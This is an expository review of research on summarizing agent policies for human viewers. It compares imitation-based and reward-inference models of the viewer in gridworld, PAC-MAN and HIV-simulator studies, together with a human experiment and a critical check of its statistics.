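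The greedy program can end up with the second summary. After one pair, the viewer has seen only one action and predicts it everywhere. *Stay* in cell 4 leaves six errors, and any other pair leaves four, so the program has six equally good ways to start. Suppose it starts with cell 1. Adding cell 7 then leaves a single error, in cell 4. Adding cell 4 next would correct that error but spread *stay* to cells 3 and 5, raising the number of errors from one to two. So the program adds a pair that causes no new errors, such as cell 2, and finishes with one error. If it had started with cell 3 and then picked cell 5, adding cell 4 would have completed the perfect summary.

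An extra example can make an imitating viewer less accurate, so the guarantee for greedy set cover does not carry over. SCOT does not have this problem, because an extra demonstration can never enlarge the class of possible rewards. The remaining error is also serious because it falls on the blue cell, but the rule gives it the same weight as an error anywhere else.

### Examples on both sides of each change

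The perfect summary consists of the blue cell and its two neighbours, where the agent's action changes. Zhu and colleagues give a simpler example of the same idea in their overview of machine teaching. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where items below the threshold are negative and items above it are positive. The learner needs about 1,000 examples if they are random. An active learner needs about 10 questions, since each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

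On the corridor's chain, the two examples do not have to be close together. The viewer changes its prediction halfway between two labelled cells with different actions, so only the position of the halfway point matters. *Right* in cell 1 and *left* in cell 7 would be enough if the agent simply turned around in the middle. But *stay* applies only to cell 4, so its example has to be there, and the examples of *right* and *left* must then be in cells 3 and 5 to put the halfway points where the action changes.

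Such a summary grows with the number of changes in the policy, not the number of states. In a corridor of 101 cells with blue in the middle, three pairs would still be enough. But a policy for a two-dimensional grid with randomly coloured tiles changes throughout the grid. Lage and colleagues tried summaries of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 pairs for their 81-cell grid, and the imitating viewer improved with every increase.

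Other viewers who imitate can manage with less. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, studied a learner who describes every possible choice by its features, gives each feature a weight, and takes the choice with the highest score. Seeing the agent take action *a* in state *s* tells this learner that *a* must outscore every alternative *b*:

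$$w \cdot \big(\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)\big) > 0.$$

These are half-spaces, as in SCOT, but they compare the features of the choices themselves rather than those of the futures that follow. Finding the smallest complete summary is again a set cover problem. Bharti and colleagues prove it NP-hard and give an approximate method whose summaries are longer than the shortest by at most a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of actions.

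One example is a game with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the one furthest to the right if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two demonstrations are enough to teach the whole rule to a learner whose features are the slot's position and the number of edges. The first demonstration can show that the right-hand diamond wins a tie, and the second that a single extra edge outweighs being five slots further left.

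Two demonstrations can involve at most two of the six slots, yet the learner then picks correctly from all six. The Gaussian random field can't do this because it treats actions as unrelated labels, so it can only predict those it has seen. It is debatable whether Bharti and colleagues' learner is still copying, since its weights on edges and position work much like a reward for the next move. The method requires that some set of weights reproduces the policy exactly, and that the teacher knows which features the learner uses.

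People may not benefit from examples right next to a change as much as these learners do. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues taught 600 people to sort lines into two categories by length, using 20 examples each. They chose the examples with a model that compares a new line to remembered ones. With nearly perfect recall, the model did equally well with examples close to the boundary, far from it or spread out, as long as they were symmetrical around it. A version with limited recall, fitted to earlier human data, did best with examples far from the boundary and worst with examples close to it.

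The participants behaved like the second version. Those who saw only lines close to the boundary did worse even than those who saw random examples. Of all participants, 97% could tell which of the two lines nearest the boundary was longer, so poor eyesight was not the cause. Patil and colleagues favour the explanation that similar examples from opposite categories are easy to confuse in memory. That should matter less for a policy summary that stays on the screen, as it did in the experiment by Lage and colleagues. Still, where the policy allows it, a designer could use examples at equal distances from a change in action instead of right beside it.

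The number of examples in a summary, which is necessarily small, may matter too. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues also used a model of this kind to look for the best rocks for teaching geological categories. As their model had predicted, training focused on small sets of rocks led to worse performance on new rocks than another condition.

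### What makes two states similar

Everything so far has depended on the weights of the links. A *kernel* computes these weights from the features of the two states. One that Lage and colleagues used is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel. In the form that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty use, with a single length scale for all features, it is

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(s_i) - \phi(s_j)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

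The *length scale* σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If the cell number is the only feature in the corridor and σ is 1, the link is 0.37 between neighbouring cells and 0.018 between cells two apart, which is close to the chain used above. If σ is 10, the link is 0.99 between neighbouring cells and 0.70 even between the two ends of the corridor, so the viewer can hardly tell the cells apart. After seeing cells 3, 4 and 5, it gives every action a score of about a third in every unseen cell, and none would pass a cut-off of 0.5.

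Very short length scales also have a drawback. As σ approaches zero, the method repeatedly finds the unlabelled item nearest to a labelled one, gives it that neighbour's label, and then treats it as labelled. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty expect this to work well only when the groups are extremely well separated.

A poor measure of similarity can also spread one label across too much of the graph. When Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty compared scanned 1s and 2s pixel by pixel, their method classified most of the digits as 1s. They corrected this by adjusting the scores to match the expected proportion of each digit. A summariser can instead find where an action has spread too far and add an example there, although this uses up part of the summary.

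Each feature can also have its own length scale. A short one makes the viewer sensitive to small differences in that feature, and a very long one makes the viewer ignore it. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty tuned a separate length scale for each of the 256 pixels in their digits, which raised accuracy from 94.7% to 98.0% with the plain cut-off. In a summary, the length scales would describe what the viewer pays attention to. In the corridor, a long scale for the cell number and a short one for colour would model the viewer who judges similarity by colour, and the reverse would model the viewer who judges it by nearness.

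No setting can help if the features leave out what the agent responds to. Two unseen states with identical features have identical links, so they always receive the same prediction. In the random grid, the reward-inferring viewer needs only the colour of each tile, because it can work out where each move leads. An imitating viewer with the same features would have to predict one action for all blue tiles and one for all red tiles, wherever they were. Lage and colleagues therefore added the colours of the neighbouring tiles, so that the imitating viewer would know what colour each move leads to. They call this "short-term temporal information".

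This helps only one step ahead. In the corridor, the colours of the neighbouring cells distinguish cell 3, with blue on its right, from cell 5, with blue on its left. But cells 2 and 6 are both white with white on either side, and the agent goes right in one and left in the other. For the random grid, Lage and colleagues chose a summary for the imitating viewer and later showed it to people. Even with the extra features, the imitating viewer predicted only 63% of unseen cells correctly from that summary.

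The features for PAC-MAN gave the imitating viewer more help. The game had a grid of six by seven cells with one food pellet, a wall around three sides of the pellet, and one ghost. The agent headed for the nearest food unless that would lead to a collision with the ghost. The reward-inferring viewer's features were the distance to the food and whether Pac-Man had just eaten or been eaten. A viewer who can only copy can't use distance, because that requires planning which move would reduce it. The imitating viewer instead got the direction of the food and whether a move in each direction would hit a wall or the ghost. These features almost directly give the agent's move, so the designer has in effect already done part of the planning. In the HIV simulator, both viewers used the same six blood measurements.

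People may not use the same features and kernel as the simulated viewer. Lage and colleagues chose kernels and length scales by how accurately the simulated viewer could reconstruct the policy from a summary chosen for it, which may not select the most humanlike imitator. The best kernel also differed between domains. It was an RBF kernel for the HIV summary that people saw and a polynomial kernel for the grid, with similarity increasing with the number of matching tile colours. A person looking at blood measurements in a bar chart might instead judge similarity by the chart's overall shape.

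The Gaussian random field also relies on the unseen states more than a person might. It spreads actions from the example states to distant ones through the states in between, so the simulated viewer's predictions depend on which other states exist. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty demonstrate the benefit on points arranged in two intertwined spirals, where the method can follow both spirals to the end from one label on each. Rogers, Kalish and colleagues (2010), in *Humans Learn Using Manifolds, Reluctantly*, found that participants strongly preferred to divide items with a simple cut-off on one feature, although some conditions could encourage them to follow the shape of the unlabelled items. Viewers of the coloured grid could see every tile between one example and the next, but viewers of the HIV summary saw only a dozen example patients and the cases they had to predict, without the hundreds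 of intermediate states through which the simulated viewer spreads its labels.

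## What does a wrong assumption about the viewer cost in simulation?

A wrong assumption about the viewer can ruin a summary for one kind of viewer and do no harm to the other. Suppose a summary of the corridor has room for three pairs. SCOT needs only one inequality there, and any part of the agent's behaviour yields it, so SCOT could pick the agent's first three steps from the left-hand end, which are *right* in cells 1, 2 and 3. A reward-inferring viewer who considers only colour concludes that blue is better than white and predicts all four unseen cells correctly. An imitating viewer has seen only *right*, so they predict it in cells 4 to 7 and get all four wrong. An agent that acted as this viewer predicts would walk across blue and on into the right-hand wall, earning an average of 0.49 over the seven starting cells, against 8.40 for the real agent.

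With the imitation summary of cells 3, 4 and 5, both the imitating viewer and the reward-inferring viewer get all four unseen cells right, although any one of the three pairs would have been enough for the reward-inferring viewer. In this corridor, the only wrong assumption that leads to errors is that the viewer infers a reward when the viewer in fact imitates.

That mistake is worse than picking three cells at random, which would give the imitating viewer 60% accuracy on average, counting a tie between two actions as half right. Of the 35 ways to choose three cells out of seven, only two leave this viewer wrong about every unseen cell: cells 1 to 3 and their mirror image, cells 5 to 7. SCOT would do little better by starting its three steps elsewhere, because the agent stops when it reaches blue. No run crosses to the other side, so the imitating viewer always gets at least the far side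 wrong.

Only the imitating viewer makes mistakes with a mismatched summary here, because the reward is so simple. If the reward-inferring viewer thinks the agent might also care about the cell number, a mismatch can lead both viewers into mistakes. A complete summary for the reward-inferring viewer then needs *right in cell 1* and *left in cell 7*, which show that blue is worth at least 3.35 times as much as being one cell further along. The pairs in cells 3, 4 and 5 show only that the factor is at least 2.9, because blue is so close to those cells that an agent would go there even if it valued blue a little less. A viewer who settled on a factor of 3, for an agent drawn to high numbers, would wrongly expect it to head for the right-hand wall from cell 6 and to stay there in cell 7. The imitating viewer still makes at least one mistake with the reward summary, whichever pair is added to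 those in cells 1 and 7.

### Three small worlds

In their main 2019 study, Lage and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong assumption about the viewer. In three domains, they chose summaries with each extraction model, gave every summary to both simulated viewers, and averaged the results over 75 random restarts.

The random gridworld is a square of 81 tiles in five colours, in which only the agent moves. It is similar to the grids on which Brown and Niekum tested SCOT. A program assigns the rewards 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 to the colours at random. It then computes the best policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to, until the values converge.

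The PAC-MAN domain adds a ghost that moves towards Pac-Man in a completely predictable way. Pac-Man heads for the nearest safe food, a rule that has no discount factor, so Lage and colleagues had to choose one for the reward-inferring viewer and picked 0.95.

They included the HIV simulator as a domain without navigation. Each of its two drugs can be on or off, which makes four actions. The policy comes from fitted Q iteration, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action from recorded experience.

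| | Random gridworld | PAC-MAN | HIV simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the policy | Value iteration | Fixed rule | Fitted Q iteration |
| Features for the reward-inferring viewer | Colour of the tile | Distance to food; whether Pac-Man has just eaten or been eaten | Six blood measurements |
| Features for the imitating viewer | Colours of the tile and its neighbours | Direction of food; wall or ghost in each direction | Six blood measurements |
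| Pairs in the summary, main study | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Pairs in the summary, earlier abstract | 48 | 24 | 24 |

In the main study, Lage and colleagues measured accuracy by counting correct predictions over every unseen state in the first two domains, and over the unseen states from five episodes of 200 steps in the HIV simulator. They measured value difference by running the real and reconstructed policies for ten steps from every state in the first two domains, and for five full episodes from the initial state in the HIV simulator. They rescaled the value differences to run from 0 to 1 because the raw numbers are hard to interpret. The rescaled values can therefore show which summary is better within a domain, but not whether a mismatch reduces value more in one domain than in another.

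Lage and colleagues chose the summary sizes through a search. For each viewer, they tried summaries of 12 to 60 pairs. They tested these sizes with six versions of the imitating viewer, which differed in kernel, length scale and degree, and with trajectories of one to four steps for the reward-inferring viewer. They then chose the smallest size beyond which the best settings stayed the same. In the grid, the imitating viewer kept improving with every extra pair, so they based the size on the reward-inferring viewer's results.

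### What the mismatch cost

Both viewers generally did best with the summary chosen for them, usually by a wide margin. The difference was starkest in the grid. For the two grid summaries later shown to people, the viewers predicted 63% and 91% of the unseen cells correctly with their own summaries, but only 20% to 24% with each other's. Random guessing gets 20%. Lage and colleagues picked those two summaries because they showed this pattern, so the average loss may have been smaller.

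Which viewer did better depended on the domain. When each had its own summary, the reward-inferring viewer did better on both measures in the grid, and the imitating viewer did better on both in the HIV simulator. In PAC-MAN, the imitating viewer was more accurate but about equal on value. Lage and colleagues attribute this to how well each model can express the policy. The grid agent maximises a reward based on colour, so a viewer who has inferred that reward and can plan will reproduce the policy exactly, while the imitating viewer sees only one tile ahead.

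In the other two domains, PAC-MAN and the HIV simulator, the reward-inferring viewer has to represent the policy in a form that may not fit it. Nobody derived the PAC-MAN rule from a weighted sum of this viewer's three features, while the imitating viewer's features nearly specify the next move. In the HIV simulator, the reward-inferring viewer plans over 100 clusters of states instead of the states themselves. Lage and colleagues illustrate the PAC-MAN reward in their talk slides as a combination of pellets and ghosts, but for the HIV simulator they write only "Reward = ???".

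Even in the grid, where reward inference works well, an imitating viewer did better with the imitation summary. A designer therefore cannot just choose summaries for the model that reconstructs a policy best, because the person looking at the summary may not reason as that model does.

There were two exceptions to the main result. In PAC-MAN, the reward-inferring viewer did about as well with the imitation summary as with its own, on both measures, whereas the imitating viewer did much worse with the reward summary. The mismatch also hurt only one of the viewers in the corridor, and the reason may be the same. The reward depends on only three features, so a dozen examples chosen for imitation could easily contain enough evidence to infer it.

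The other exception was in the HIV simulator, where a reward summary made of four-step trajectories gave the imitating viewer low accuracy but also a low value difference. The corridor can produce the same combination. Suppose the summary shows a three-step run in which the agent starts in cell 2, moves right twice and then stays. The imitating viewer predicts cell 1 correctly but predicts that the agent will stay in cells 5, 6 and 7, for an accuracy of one in four. If every episode starts in cell 1, though, the imagined agent takes the same route as the real one and earns the same reward.

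That cannot be the whole explanation for the HIV result. Accuracy there was measured only on states from the recorded episodes, so at least some of the viewer's errors were in situations that arise in treatment. The wrong drugs must have made little difference in many of them, or later decisions must have made up for the errors. This summary would have been useful to someone who wanted to know how patients would fare under the agent, but not to a doctor who wanted to anticipate its next prescription.

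Huang and colleagues had run a similar comparison in 2017, but only among viewers who infer rewards. They generated eight sequences of traffic scenes: one for exact inference, six for approximate inference and one at random. They showed each sequence to seven ideal viewers, two of whom reason identically, and measured how much probability each viewer then gave to the car's true reward weights. Every viewer learned most from the sequence that a program had optimised for it, which they point out is true by design.

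The results of the 2019 experiments are also largely unsurprising, since a summary chosen to minimise an imitating viewer's errors should serve that viewer at least as well as one chosen for someone else. The size of the loss is more useful to know, and it varied greatly between viewers in the driving study. The exact viewer learned the weights equally well from all eight sequences, including the random one, from which the approximate viewers learned very little. Sequences chosen for a viewer who confuses trajectories that pass close to one another worked well for most of the other viewers. Choosing a summary therefore requires knowing how a viewer infers rewards, not only that they do.

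### Summaries that tolerate a mismatch

Earlier in 2019, Lage and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from the same three domains in their abstract *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*. They used 20 restarts, measured only accuracy, and gave the viewers twice as many pairs in the grid and in PAC-MAN. Every viewer was again most accurate with the summary chosen for it. But in PAC-MAN and the HIV simulator, accuracy fell much less with some summaries than with others when they were shown to a viewer they weren't chosen for.

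The grid summaries showed 48 of the 81 cells, leaving only 33 to predict, yet a viewer of a different kind from the one assumed still could not reconstruct the policy well. The charts allow a rough comparison between domains. Their colour scale for accuracy runs from 60% to 100% in the grid, but only from 80% to 100% in PAC-MAN and the HIV simulator. If these scales cover all the results, no mismatch in those two domains lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

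Trajectory length affected how well a reward summary worked for a viewer it wasn't designed for. In PAC-MAN, the imitating viewer did better with two-step trajectories than with three or four steps. In the HIV simulator, lengths of two and three both beat four. Shorter trajectories probably help because consecutive states tend to be similar. A budget of 24 pairs allows twelve two-step trajectories or six four-step ones, and the twelve give the imitating viewer more varied states to learn from.

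However, shorter trajectories give the maximum-entropy viewer less to match. In the grid, the reward summaries that suited this viewer best had three or four steps in both studies. The comparison no longer included the lengths that would probably have helped an imitating viewer most, which may partly explain why Lage and colleagues found no tolerant summary there.

In the HIV simulator, the reward-inferring viewer reconstructed the policy better from an imitation summary chosen with a length scale of 10 than from one chosen with a length scale of 1. Lage and colleagues do not explain this. It may be because with a long scale each example influences distant states as well as near ones, so there is less benefit to placing examples close together. Examples further apart would give a reward-inferring viewer a wider range of evidence.

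These two length scales also defined two different imitating viewers, and each did best with the summary made for it. If a designer correctly assumes imitation but misjudges how quickly similarity fades in the viewer's mind, the viewer also does worse.

The main study tested only length scales of 0.1 and 1, so it could not confirm that longer scales help. Its stronger emphasis on matching may therefore partly reflect which summaries it compared. Both studies also chose settings by how accurate each viewer was with its own summary. Suppose one setting gives its own viewer 90% accuracy and the other viewer 40%, while a second setting gives them 88% and 80%. This procedure would choose the first, which makes sense if the designer knows how the viewer reasons, but a designer who does not know would much prefer the second. The experiments therefore show how much accuracy is lost to a mismatch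 when nobody has tried to guard against it, and a designer who did try might be able to reduce that loss.

### What changed besides the reasoning

In the grid and in PAC-MAN, a mismatched viewer differed from the assumed one in its features as well as its reasoning, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from the difference in features. One could test this by choosing a summary for an imitating viewer with one set of features and showing it to an imitating viewer with another. If accuracy fell nearly as much as it did when one viewer imitated and the other inferred rewards, most of the loss would come from the features.

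A mismatch also reduced accuracy in the HIV simulator, which offers the cleanest comparison of the three because both viewers used the same six measurements. The comparison is still imperfect because only the reward-inferring viewer worked with clusters. Lage and colleagues checked how much detail the clusters lose by predicting the most common action in each one, and these predictions were right more than 95% of the time. Clustering could therefore explain a few percentage points of this viewer's errors, but not a large gap.

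The summaries also differed in form, since imitation summaries consist of separate states and most of the reward summaries consist of runs of consecutive ones. A maximum-entropy viewer who receives 24 separate steps has little to match in each, however well chosen the states are. This may explain some of the reward-inferring viewer's trouble with imitation summaries in the grid. Showing a short run from each state in the imitation summary could separate the effect of the states from the effect of the form.

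Of the two extraction methods, only imitation directly optimises accuracy, so comparing the two viewers by accuracy alone favours the imitating one. That could be why the imitating viewer did better on accuracy but not on value in PAC-MAN. The bias matters less in the other two domains, because in each the same viewer did better on both measures.

The crossed comparison also lacks a random summary. Lage and colleagues plotted random summaries when choosing sizes and settings, but only beside summaries chosen for the same viewer. In the corridor, an imitating viewer does far better with three random cells than with the reward summary. If that were common in larger domains, a designer who knew nothing about the viewer might do better picking states at random than optimising for the wrong model.

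The grid and PAC-MAN have few enough states to list in full, and clustering reduces the continuous HIV simulator to 100 states, so the simulated reward-inferring viewer can plan from a complete table of transitions. In a larger world, a summary of the same length would show a smaller share of the states. An imitating viewer would then have fewer examples for each region of the state space, while a reward-inferring viewer could still generalise if the reward stayed simple. But planning would also become harder, and errors in the inferred reward could affect more states. It isn't obvious which kind of mismatch would become more harmful. The agents in these experiments were also built to do their tasks well, so the results don't measure how much harm a mismatch does when a summary is meant to reveal a fault.

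Nobody appears to have repeated the crossed comparison since 2019, and new methods still tend to assume a single kind of viewer. For example, a method published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) selects demonstrations for a viewer who infers rewards by Bayesian IRL.

In the closest later simulation, from *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), teachers chose demonstrations for artificial learners that differed in how much of their surroundings they could see. For learners with a small field of view, teachers with an accurate model of the learner's behaviour chose significantly more useful demonstrations than teachers with an approximate one. For learners who could see everything, the difference was not significant, and even teachers with no model of the learner came closer to the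 best possible choice. Like the exact viewer in the driving study, a learner with few limitations could learn adequately from examples chosen for someone else.

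## How do people reason from a summary, and does matching it to them help?

People use both inverse planning and imitation to reason from a summary. Matching the summary to their reasoning seems to have helped in one of the two domains Lage and colleagues tested and made no measurable difference in the other. The evidence for both findings is their 2019 experiment with 147 people, which nobody appears to have repeated.

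### The 2019 experiment

Lage and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one summary of one agent and received $1.50, plus up to $1 for accurate predictions. In the random gridworld, 36 people saw an imitation summary and 39 saw a reward summary. In the HIV simulator, the numbers were 37 and 35.

The researchers left out PAC-MAN because people already have ideas about how to play it. For the same reason, they disguised the names of the disease, drugs and blood measurements in the HIV simulator. They expected people to use reward inference less in the HIV simulator than in the grid, because the effects of the drugs are harder to foresee than the effects of a move.

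Participants in the grid task saw the whole board, with the actions in the summary drawn as arrows. In the reward summary, each four-step path had its own colour. Participants in the HIV task saw each state as a bar chart of the six measurements, with the agent's treatment written above it. To fit on one page, the HIV summaries had 12 state-treatment pairs, half as many as in the main simulations. The imitation summary showed them as a grid of 12 separate charts, and the reward summary showed them as four runs of three consecutive charts.

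Participants first had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They then predicted three actions for practice and nine that counted, with the summary still on the screen. Afterwards, they briefly explained in writing how they had decided.

### What the participants wrote

One of the researchers sorted participants' accounts into imitation, reward inference and neither, and a second checked the result. In the HIV simulator, 78% of participants described imitation. A typical account was "Tried to match to a similar patient on the left". The researchers counted only one person's account as reward inference: "Treatment A is used to decrease middle ones".

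The grid accounts were more mixed, with 27% describing reward inference and 15% describing imitation. One participant was "trying to make the fastest path to a blue square", while another wrote, "I tried to use the nearest tile as a guide." More than half, such as "Just a gut feeling honestly", were too vague to classify.

Lage and colleagues printed every account with its code in an appendix, where the counts differ slightly from the percentages in the main text. In the HIV simulator, 54 of the 72 accounts (75%) have an imitation code. In the grid, 14 of the 75 (19%) do, although the main text compares scores for only 11 imitators. The number of people coded for reward inference in the grid is 20 in both places.

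They describe the grid participants as tending towards reward inference, but the counts are too small to be strong evidence of that. If the two strategies were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11 would occur about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as the appendix's 20 to 14 would occur about two times in five.

Clear accounts were also hard to separate from vague ones. One grid participant had "no idea, except that I followed the behavior of the closest tile", which sounds like imitation. Another participant had looked at the colour of the squares the agent "mostly preferred to move toward", which sounds like reward inference. Both accounts were classed as unclear. The second researcher checked the first one's codes instead of sorting the accounts independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed.

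Some participants in the HIV task may have wanted to reason about the agent's goal but lacked the information. One was "unsure what each bar represents (good or bad?)", and another would have picked treatment A if its results were better. Both accounts were classified as unclear. Because the names were disguised, participants could not tell whether a high bar meant a healthy patient or a sick one, and they needed something like that to guess what a treatment was for. The high rate of imitation therefore shows what people do when inferring a reward is close to impossible. A doctor who saw the same charts with the real labels might reason differently.

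### What counted as similar

When describing how they judged similarity, 41 of the 54 imitators in the HIV simulator mentioned only a general resemblance between charts. Eleven compared the bars with one another, and two used the size of each bar. One participant looked for charts shaped like "an inverse parabola". Another started with the light blue bar, then checked the dark blue one, and treated a short last bar as a sign that the agent would give both drugs.

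Two charts with the same shape at different heights look alike to someone who matches shapes, but the imitation model of the viewer could treat them as very different.

In the grid, four of the 14 imitators relied on the arrows around a tile and three on the general direction of the arrows. One of them noticed that most arrows "in the same columns were going the same direction". So at least half of the imitators used position, even though they had been told that the agent went only by colour. The imitation summary was a mismatch for these people too, because its simulated viewer reasoned by imitation, as they did, but from features that left out position.

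### How well they predicted

The table compares participants' average scores with those of the simulated viewers given the same summaries. Random guessing would score 25% in the HIV simulator and 20% in the grid.

| Summary | Imitating viewer, all unseen states | Reward-inferring viewer, all unseen states | Imitating viewer, nine test states | Reward-inferring viewer, nine test states | People, nine test states |
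|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, imitation summary | 89% | 44% | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, reward summary | 76% | 91% | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, imitation summary | 63% | 20% | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, reward summary | 24% | 91% | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV simulator, people who saw the imitation summary got about four of the nine predictions right, and people who saw the reward summary got about three. The difference is statistically significant (Mann–Whitney U = 330, p < 0.001). The test compares every person in one group with every person in the other, and the person who saw the imitation summary did better in about 75% of the 1,295 pairs, counting ties as half.

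In the grid, the two groups scored almost the same, though the printed statistics for this comparison are inconsistent. Lage and colleagues list 39 people in the reward-summary group, and the appendix contains 39 accounts from it, but they report the test result with a group size of 37. Their U of 636.5 implies a two-tailed p of about 0.74 with 37 people and about 0.49 with 39. They report a two-tailed p of 0.24, which is the value a one-tailed test would give with 39 people. None of these values is close to significant, so the conclusion does not change.

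People generally did better than chance but worse than a simulated viewer with a matching summary. Lage and colleagues suggest that people used different features from the models and may have had cognitive limits that the models lack. They think the same differences may explain why people in the grid did much better than the mismatched models, which scored 11% and 22%. Someone who notices features that aren't in the model can learn from examples that are of no use to the model.

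### Did matching cause the difference in the HIV simulator?

The HIV result fits the theory well because most people imitated, and people did better with the summary chosen for imitators. But the size of the difference depends on which states Lage and colleagues tested, and its cause is uncertain because the summaries differed in more than the model of the viewer used to choose them.

The researchers chose test states where the simulated viewers would do well with a matched summary and badly with a mismatched one, as they had in the main simulations. The states also had to cover the agent's actions evenly. This is a reasonable way to test whether people react to a mismatch at all, but it exaggerates how much a mismatch would matter in ordinary use. Over all unseen states, giving the imitating viewer the reward summary lowers its accuracy by 13 percentage points, from 89% to 76%. On the nine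 test states, it lowers accuracy by 33 points, from six correct to three.

These figures depend on the original table's caption being correct. According to the caption, each row represents the viewer assumed when choosing the summary, but the heatmaps in the same paper swap the rows and columns. If the caption is wrong, the loss over all states is 45 points, which is larger than the loss measured on the test states.

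If the caption is right, the practical benefit for people could be small. People gained 12 points from the imitation summary on the test states, about a third of the simulated viewer's gain. Over all states the viewer gained 13 points, and a third of that is four or five points. This extrapolation is rough, since people might get a different fraction of the viewer's gain on ordinary states, but it is a better guide to everyday use than the 12 points.

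The layout is another possible cause. One group saw 12 separate patients, and the other saw four patients at three consecutive moments each, which gave it fewer distinct examples to match against. A row of charts can also lead people to look for change over time. One person with the reward summary tried "to see the difference in the way the graphs moved", which doesn't help find a similar patient.

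Any 12 varied patients might therefore have helped people as much as the 12 that the program chose. A third group with randomly chosen patients would have tested this, but the experiment had no such group. It also used only one summary of each kind per domain, and everyone in a domain answered the same nine questions. The small p-value means that other participants would probably show the same difference with these two summaries. It does not indicate how often another imitation summary would beat another reward summary.

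When the domain was unfamiliar and the charts had no meaningful labels, most people looked for the most similar example. They correctly predicted about one more action in nine from separate examples chosen for imitation than from short runs chosen for reward inference. Designers who expect such viewers therefore have good reason to avoid summaries made of a few runs. There is less evidence that they also need to optimise the examples for a particular model of similarity.

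### Why the summary made no difference in the grid

An average can hide two opposite effects. Suppose 54% of the grid participants had behaved exactly like the simulated imitating viewer and the rest exactly like the reward-inferring one. Both groups would then have averaged 52%, even though every participant would have done far better with a matched summary than with a mismatched one.

However, Lage and colleagues also found no difference between the summaries among the reward-inferring participants, which counts against this explanation. The simulated reward-inferring viewer got all nine test states right from the reward summary but only two from the imitation summary. Only 20 participants were reward-inferring, 12 with the reward summary and 8 with the imitation summary, and the paper gives no separate averages for them. Twenty is too few to rule out a modest difference, but a gap as large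 as the simulated one should have been visible.

These participants probably needed less evidence than the simulated viewer because they assumed a simpler reward. Many described an agent that walks to the nearest blue tile and stops. Someone who expects a single goal can form that idea after seeing the agent stop on blue a few times, whichever summary they see. The maximum-entropy viewer doesn't assume a single goal, so it must fit a weight for every colour. In their talk slides, Lage and colleagues suggest adding "Sparsity assumptions" to the reward-inferring model, so that it assumes most features don't matter.

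The simpler theory also leads to wrong predictions, which could explain why these participants averaged 66% and not 100%. The agent's reward depends on all five colours, one of which carries a penalty of 100. Someone who thinks only about blue will predict that the agent goes straight across that colour, when it actually goes around. One participant knew that the agent was heading for the nearest blue square but could not tell whether it preferred left or right. Each test state had a single best action, so the other colours may have settled some choices that looked like ties to a person thinking only of blue.

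Participants' scores were much more strongly related to how they reasoned than to which summary they saw. Those who described reward inference averaged 66%, against 27% for those who described imitation (U = 188, p < 0.001). If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who inferred a reward scores higher about 85% of the time. The imitators' score is surprisingly low given that most of them saw the imitation summary, from which the simulated imitator scored 78%. This may be partly because they used position instead of colour.

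The people whose accounts were unclear scored roughly 27% on average, calculated by subtracting the two classified groups from the total. That is the same as the imitators' average and not far above chance. If many of these people had inferred the reward but couldn't explain it, they should have scored higher. Most of them were probably imitating or guessing, so reward inference may have been less common than it appears from the 20-to-11 split.

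The study did not assign participants a way of reasoning, and they described theirs only after making their predictions. Someone who discovers that the agent's goal is blue will score well and be able to describe their reasoning clearly, while someone who never finds a pattern may resort to copying nearby arrows. The scores therefore cannot show that the imitators would have reached 66% if they had been told to think about goals.

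The summary may also have influenced how people reasoned. With the reward summary, 12 of 39 grid participants described reward inference and 4 described imitation. With the imitation summary, 8 of 36 described reward inference and 10 described imitation. The HIV accounts lean the same way, with 33 of the 39 people listed with the imitation summary describing imitation, against 21 of the 33 listed with the reward summary. These group sizes differ from the 37 and 35 in the main text, so at least two labels must be wrong in one place or the other, and the differences in reasoning are small enough to be chance. Still, a coloured path that ends on blue could plausibly suggest a goal more strongly than scattered arrows do. If it does, the viewer's way of reasoning depends partly on which summary the designer chooses, so the designer cannot simply find it out beforehand and match it.

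### Familiarity and later studies

Lage and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that people may tend to imitate when a domain is unfamiliar, as HIV treatment was to their participants. Their experiment cannot test this because the two domains also differed in how easily people could foresee the result of an action, how many examples they saw, and whether the whole world fitted on the screen. Any of these differences could have made reward inference easier in the grid.

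In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) found some support for the hypothesis. Their 162 participants watched a simulated robot move around three small grid worlds and then predicted its complete route in new layouts. Some participants left optional comments, and two coders who sorted these independently agreed on 79% of them. One coder counted 25 comments that resembled reward inference and 7 that resembled imitation, and the other counted 27 and 9. One of the imitation comments mentioned "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage".

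In the first of Lee and colleagues' two studies, people saw two or three demonstrations per world, and 32% of the comments resembled reward inference. In the second, people saw five, and 68% of the comments did. Lee and colleagues connect this with people becoming more familiar with a world as they see more demonstrations. But the comments were few and voluntary, and the tutorials had explained that the robot gained or lost points for particular events, which may have encouraged people to think about rewards.

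The comments also suggest that one person can reason in both ways. Of the 15 people who left more than one usable comment, 8 kept the same style, 4 changed, and the coders disagreed about the other 3. Lee and colleagues suspect that people changed their approach as the worlds became easier or harder. A summary that fits a person's reasoning in one task might then not fit it in the next.

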